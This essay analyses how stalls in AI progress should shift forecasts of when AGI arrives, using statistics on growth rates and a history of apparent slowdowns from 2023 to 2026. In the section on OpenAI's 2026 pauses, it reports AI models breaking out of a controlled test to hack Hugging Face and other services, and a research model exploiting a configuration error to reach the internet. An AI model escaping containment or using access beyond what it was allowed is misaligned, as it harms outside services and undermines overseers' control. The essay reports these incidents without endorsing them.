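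A stall that strongly suggests a lasting slowdown is a reason for longer timelines, even if its cause is unknown. Suppose effective compute has grown at half speed for a year, and the "limit" in the Bayesian example is a lasting drop to slow growth. If a forecaster gives that drop a 20% probability, the median arrival is 3.9 years from the start of the stall, and the chance of waiting more than eight years is 11%. If the probability is 60%, the median is 5.2 years and the chance of waiting more than eight years is 32%. The median moves by little more than a year, but the chance of the long wait almost triples, and a forecaster who dismissed every stall as temporary would miss that increase.

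Whether a temporary pause causes a long delay depends on what ends the burst of rapid growth. Suppose that, without a pause, rapid growth would cover four more factors of ten before giving way to slow growth. If the burst ends at a level, such as a maximum share of the economy or of chip-making capacity, a one-year halt postpones everything by a year, because the money and factory space that developers did not use are still available afterwards. If the burst ends on a date, because investors will wait only so long for profits, a year of rapid growth is permanently lost. A threshold five factors of ten away, which would have taken seven years to reach, would then take ten.

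Aschenbrenner's limits on spending and chip design are ceilings that a short pause does not change, so such a pause adds little support to his argument. 80,000 Hours similarly expects that an economic crisis, a conflict over Taiwan or a regulatory crackdown would delay larger training runs by several years, and does not say that any of these would make AGI impossible. Aschenbrenner's argument applies in full when the pause is the first sign that the burst of scaling has ended, for instance because customers have stopped paying for better models or investors have left for good.

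The burst is not certain to end, either. 80,000 Hours points out that if AI earned trillions of dollars, companies could pay two or three times as much for electricity and invest far more in chip factories. AI systems might also take over enough research to keep progress going. The article's author roughly estimates a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives within a few years, a 30% chance that it arrives somewhat later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else, but warns that these numbers could easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day.

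Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, ran a critique of Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027. According to the critique, the remaining obstacles are not insurmountable but will take new tools and more time. If researchers mainly need time, a hardware pause slows progress less than the compute-based calculations imply, because researchers can keep working through it. The slow years after the burst would also be more productive, and the contrast between AGI arriving "soon" and "much later" would be less stark.

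### Telling a pause from a slowdown

Evidence that separates a pause from a lasting slowdown arrives only once growth resumes, and measurement errors determine how long it takes to become clear. Take quarterly estimates of new AI chips, fit a straight line to their logarithms, and use its slope as the yearly growth rate. With n quarterly figures, the typical error in the slope is:

error in yearly growth = 4 × s × √(12 ÷ (n³ − n))

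Here s is the typical error in each figure, and the 4 converts quarters into years. The error shrinks quickly as the series gets longer, because a longer series has more points and spreads them over more time. By a common standard, a test should give a false alarm only 5% of the time and detect a real change 80% of the time. To meet that standard, the difference in growth rates must be at least 2.8 times the error.

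Epoch AI's range for the B300 chip in late 2025 implies an s of about 10%, and the more typical range, in which the top is twice the bottom, implies about 20%. If the old trend was growth of 2.5x a year, the number of quarterly figures needed is:

| Growth after the change | Errors of 10% | Errors of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 |
| 1.6x a year (half speed) | 5 | 7 |
| 2x a year | 7 | 11 |

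A complete halt would be clear in about a year. A slowdown from 2.5x to 2x might take nearly three years to confirm, although it would eventually matter more than a halt of a few months. After a pause, an observer would have to start measuring again once growth resumed, so it might take a year to establish that growth had stopped and up to three more to learn whether it had returned to its old rate. A full catch-up would be easier to recognise, because growth would be faster than before the pause.

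These are best cases because they assume that the observer knows the old trend exactly, knows when the change happened, and has figures with independent errors. Chip sales come in generations, so a weak quarter often follows another weak quarter. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 7 and 11 quarters in the last row become roughly 10 and 16. An observer who doesn't know when the change happened may test several dates. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Tests for neighbouring dates overlap, so the true figure is lower, but reporting only the most striking date still makes a trend break look more certain than it is.

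A slowdown shows up earlier in quarterly additions of chips than in installed compute, which determines what developers can do. If the growth of new chip supply fell to half speed, quarterly additions would be 37% below trend after a year, while installed compute would be only 14% below.

An observer doesn't have to wait for a formal test before changing their mind. Suppose the observer in the Bayesian example, who was left with a 31% belief in a lasting limit, takes that limit to be a fall to half speed. If growth resumes, the errors are 20%, and the new figures lie exactly on the slower path, belief in the slowdown would rise to 38% after three quarters, 51% after four, 70% after five and 89% after six. It would pass 50% about nine months before the formal test would be expected to give a clear result.

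That difference is large compared with the speed of AI progress. Confirming a fall from 2.5x to 2x a year could take 11 quarters, and a time horizon that doubles every four months would double eight times in that period. If the slowdown halved the pace, the horizon would still double four times, which would take it from 16 hours to 256 hours, or about a month and a half of full-time work.

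## Apparent stalls in AI progress since 2023 and how forecasters read them

Observers have suspected a stall in AI progress at least once a year since 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts these episodes on one scale. The table lists some of the models that held the highest score and shows how fast the record rose between rows.

| Release | Record holder | ECI | Points a year since previous row |
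|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 3 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 29 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 23 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 13 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 10 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 14 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 15 |

According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index began. At that ratio, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling about every four months. The rates in the last column are rough because each score is an estimate. The 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, runs from 151.5 to 158.4. Old scores also shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new results, because it estimates all the scores together.

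### GPT-4's year at the top

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after OpenAI released it in March 2023. Epoch AI points out that the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The top score still rose slowly after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and by June 2024 it was only 4.2 points above GPT-4's score from 15 months earlier. In October 2023, Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that he thought GPT technology had reached a plateau, though he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

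The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, so a shortage of new hardware cannot explain the flat record. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in 2022, before that growth. Its rivals had to install their new chips, train models on them and test the results, so much of the benefit appeared only in 2024.

A single unusually good model can also make progress appear to stall. If the best models normally improve by 8 points a year, a model that starts 8 points above the trend will keep the lead for a year, even if every competitor improves at the normal rate. At 14 points a year, the same head start lasts seven months. Leads have become much shorter. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

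Meanwhile, models were getting cheaper to use, which the ECI does not measure. In May 2024 OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens for GPT-4o, a sixth of GPT-4's original price.

The record then rose 12.7 points in six months. Epoch AI estimates that it had grown about 8 points a year before April 2024, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. If the record had grown 8 points a year from GPT-4's score, it would have reached 135.8 in June 2024 and 139.8 in December. It was 5.8 points below that path in June but 2.9 points above it by December.

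### The reports of diminishing returns in November 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg described similar trouble at other developers. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that gains had levelled off from scaling up pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on social media that "there is no wall".

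By then OpenAI had released its first reasoning models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The full version of o1 followed in December and o3 in April 2025. That April, the record was more than 10 points higher than at the time of the reports.

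The reports were at least partly right about pre-training. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but it never led the index, because o1 held first place until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March. Anyone who took the reports as evidence about AI progress in general was wrong, because developers had found another productive use for their compute.

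In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these three best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The jump helps explain why the record rose by about 25 points a year in late 2024 and then settled nearer to 14.

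Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1-mini, and a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons to October. A jump in scores in September could still produce the April date if the fitted lines have to meet, because the steeper line must start earlier to reach the later scores.

The index itself is also open to objection. *General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI, compares the ECI to IQ, where the size of each step depends on the statistical model. It adds that existing AI models strongly influence which benchmarks people create. If researchers wrote more tests of mathematics and programming because reasoning models made those subjects interesting, some of the acceleration would come from the choice of tests. METR's horizons also began growing faster, but they are based mostly on software tasks, so they don't rule out this explanation.

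### The largest known training run

A list of the largest training runs gives the impression of a stall from mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Yet in September 2026 its summary page still named Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP. On trend, the largest run would have grown in those 14 months to:

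5e26 × 5^(14/12) = 3.3e27 FLOP

The hardware for such a run probably existed. Nesov estimated that a 2026 training system could perform 1.1e21 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the run would take about 87 days.

The list includes only models whose training compute is known, and the leading closed models of 2026 have no public estimates. It would therefore have stopped growing whether or not the runs did, so the halt is almost no evidence of a real stall (its likelihood ratio is close to one). The summary page was also out of date. It still listed a data centre with about 700,000 H100-equivalents as the world's largest, although Meta's Prometheus had passed that figure by May.

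GPT-5 is a better case, because it was more capable than GPT-4.5 despite having a smaller training run. The ECI record then rose 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 15 points a year.

This means that the size of the largest published training run was no longer a useful guide to capability. Progress may still have depended on compute, because reinforcement learning and experiments also use chips.

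### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. On the first day, the software that chose between a fast version and a slower reasoning version malfunctioned, so users got worse answers. Many also objected when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which it soon restored for paying customers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, called GPT-5 overdue and overhyped. Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker whether AI might not get much better than this.

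GPT-5 was a large improvement over GPT-4, scoring 24.2 points higher on the ECI. Epoch AI compared this improvement with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, using benchmarks that people cared about in each period, and found dramatic gains both times.

But few users were coming straight from the original GPT-4. OpenAI had already released o1 and o3, and GPT-5 scored only 2.9 points above o3, so about 88% of the improvement since GPT-4 had reached the public before GPT-5 launched. Models released every few months will rarely impress people as much as a single release with two years of progress.

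GPT-5 was also close to the trend. Growth of 14 points a year from o1-mini's score in September 2024 would give 149.3 by August 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150. Progress from April to August was somewhat slower, at about 10 points a year, but over four months that is a difference of less than 1.5 points from the trend, well within the uncertainty of the scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the record by another 4 points in November.

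### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI deliberately stopped some of its training. In July, its models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services that Fortune (2026) does not name. In response, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters in which its most capable models could execute code. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy.

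Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Smaller training runs and tests continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had moved resources to safety work. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

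Another pause began later that month, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and the agents found software flaws that let them reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

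OpenAI announced only on 23 October that it had resumed training its best models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had restarted three weeks earlier, so someone following the news would have thought the pause lasted a month or more.

OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards in internal tests. It released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, with a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in between. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives some of OpenAI's own results, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, and 22 points higher on a test of exploiting software flaws.

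During the pauses at one company, other developers kept releasing models and the industry's record kept rising. Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which beat GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest ECI scores.

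It is much harder to tell whether the pauses delayed OpenAI. The company said in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The two halts in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days altogether. If they had stopped all progress, the loss at 14 points a year would be:

14 × 25/365 = 0.96 points

Even six lost weeks would lower a model's score by only 1.6 points. The 90% interval for o3 is about 3 points wide, so the index could not detect either loss in a single model. According to its list of publications, Epoch AI also changed its statistical method on 4 November, which makes scores from before and after the autumn pause even harder to compare.

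The chips remained available throughout, so OpenAI could resume as soon as it was satisfied with its security.

### High scores and disappointed users

The release of GPT-6.2 Astra partly repeated the GPT-5 episode. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, collected reactions and found them mostly negative, although the model matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI. Every, a company of about 30 people that tests new models on its own work, reported that none of its staff who tried the model had switched back to it. They thought its writing was worse and that it stopped too soon on large coding projects. Some mathematicians and scientists were enthusiastic, and one said it had finished a project that they had spent two months on with another model.

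These reactions are a self-selected sample, but there is more systematic evidence of the same gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the institute expects of an employee. A manager waiting for AI that could replace an employee might reasonably report no progress that autumn, because every model had failed and a pass/fail result doesn't show improvement below the pass mark.

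Progress can also be uneven between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below the older Claude Fable 5.1's 167. In September 2026, programmers who saw no advance and mathematicians who saw a large one could both have been right.

### Models that outsiders cannot use

A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it does not affect the measured growth rate. If the delay is always three months and the top score rises 14 points a year, the best private model stays about 3.5 points ahead of the best public one.

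A change in the delay does distort apparent growth. If the delay increases from three months to six over one year, the public sees nine months of progress in twelve months, and the record rises 10.5 points instead of 14. This would look like a 25% slowdown, although the laboratories had not slowed. Stricter safety testing could lengthen the delay, as could a decision to keep a model for internal research.

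OpenAI finished GPT-6.1 Astra but never released it to the public. In other cases, developers offer a capability only to selected customers. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, and organisations must apply to use Mythos. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, that model had found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. A score for the public version would understate what each company's technology can do in the restricted areas.

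METR had unusual access to non-public information when it assessed Anthropic in October 2026. It estimated that AI progress at the company had about doubled in speed, according to a summary by Globaia. This estimate was higher than the one in Anthropic's published documentation, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. METR also said that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. The estimate is evidence that released models can understate recent progress, but other researchers cannot check it.

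OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new models as better and cheaper tools for professional work. According to Rojas, OpenAI also judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first externally deployed model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its safety rules. This leaves open whether an internal model had reached that level earlier.

### How forecasters changed their dates

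The AI Futures Project pushed its forecasts back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. When the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, in April 2025, its leader Daniel Kokotajlo had a median forecast of 2028 for AGI. By November he was saying "around 2030", and explained that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. The group later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In April 2026, after time horizons had begun to lengthen faster, the group moved its forecast for the automated coder earlier, to mid-2028.

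Some of these dates are for AGI and others are for an automated coder, which is an easier milestone, so they do not form a single series. The change in 2025 came partly from disappointing results, but the group also built a new model that December. Much of the added time came from more cautious assumptions about how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the programming.

The median date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a website that combines many forecasters' predictions, also moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, to 23 August 2028. In the same period the ECI record rose from 150 to at least 162, so a stall in measured capability cannot explain the change.

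Some of the shift to later dates may simply reflect the passage of time. If forecasters believe that every month has the same chance of success, the median wait stays the same as long as nobody succeeds, and the median date moves a year later every year. If the date moves later by less than a year over the course of a year, the median wait has shortened. In July 2026, the median wait on Metaculus was about two years and one month.

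The question requires a single system to pass a demanding conversation test, a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, and the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and to learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play. Companies have little commercial reason to enter one system for all four, so the forecast date also depends partly on when someone will choose to try. The forecast for Metaculus's separate question about the first general AI system, which has stricter conditions, stood at October 2032.

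The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, found much later dates for AGI in its survey of April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong records on earlier questions. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The survey counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

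Disagreements this wide are common. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that measured capabilities were rising quickly while the public believed in a slowdown. One reader replied with a survey of AI experts in which the median respondent gave full automation of human work a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The reader also offered to bet $10,000 against short timelines.

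### Whether reacting to stalls improved accuracy

None of these long-range dates has arrived, so nobody can yet say whether moving them later or earlier was right. Short-range forecasts can be checked, so the table compares two simple forecasters after three of the episodes. One treats the stall as a lasting slowdown and halves the earlier growth rate, while the other expects the earlier rate to continue. The earlier rate is 8 points a year for the forecasts made in 2024 and 14 for the one made in 2025.

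| Forecast made | Record at the time | Date predicted | Growth halves | Growth continues | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 130.0 | December 2024 | 132.0 | 134.0 | 142.7 |
| November 2024 | 136.6 | April 2025 | 138.3 | 140.0 | 147.1 |
| August 2025 | 150.0 | September 2026 | 157.6 | 165.2 | 166 |

The forecaster who ignored the stall came closer each time, but did well only in the last case. In 2024 both forecasters missed the arrival of reasoning models, and their forecasts differed little compared with the error they shared. Reacting less to the stall would have helped a little, but noticing that OpenAI was developing a new training method would have helped much more.

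The three rows are also weaker evidence than they seem. Reasoning models explain the outcomes of the first two, so those are closer to one case than two. Forecasters in 2024 could not have used the ECI, because Epoch AI had not yet created it, and some of the data behind the test's growth rates postdate the forecasts. Growth also resumed or continued in all three cases, so the sample necessarily favours forecasters who expect no lasting slowdown.

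Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress when there was no apparent stall. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced results at that level in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

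The AI Futures Project made the opposite error in 2025, when its scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. It moved its dates later in response, then moved them earlier in 2026 after progress was faster. Both changes were reasonable, since a forecaster who uses evidence well will sometimes reverse direction. It won't be known until at least 2028 whether the group overreacted either time.

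### Sceptics who expected a limit

Marcus had argued since 2022 that larger models alone would not fix unreliable reasoning and invented facts, and that AI would need to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He took the November 2024 reports as confirmation. The slow growth of models without reasoning partly supports him, but the rapid progress of reasoning models is harder to fit with a general plateau. In September 2026 he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. A model can set a record on every test and still fall short of AGI, so his view of AGI may be correct even though capability kept rising after each stall he pointed to.

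Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that a system that learns mainly by predicting text does not acquire the understanding of the physical world that planning requires. In September 2026, he repeated that large language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Because his claim is about the eventual limit of this method, growth before that limit does little to test it.

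A year after his remarks to Reuters, Sutskever said in an interview that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He never claimed that AI progress as a whole had reached a limit, and he expected systems that learn as well as humans in 5 to 20 years. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away because current systems could not keep learning from experience and were still poor at many ordinary tasks.

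Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the economics of AI, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", a prediction that observers can check sooner. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so developers could multiply that compute many times at a modest cost. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training budgets, each further increase becomes expensive.

If Ord is right and growth halves at the start of 2027, the ECI record would rise by 7 points that year instead of 14. That 7-point gap is at least as wide as the 90% interval for most leading models, so a careful observer might see it by early 2028. A fall to 11 points a year would take longer to detect, and companies could produce the same figure by keeping their best models private for a few more months.
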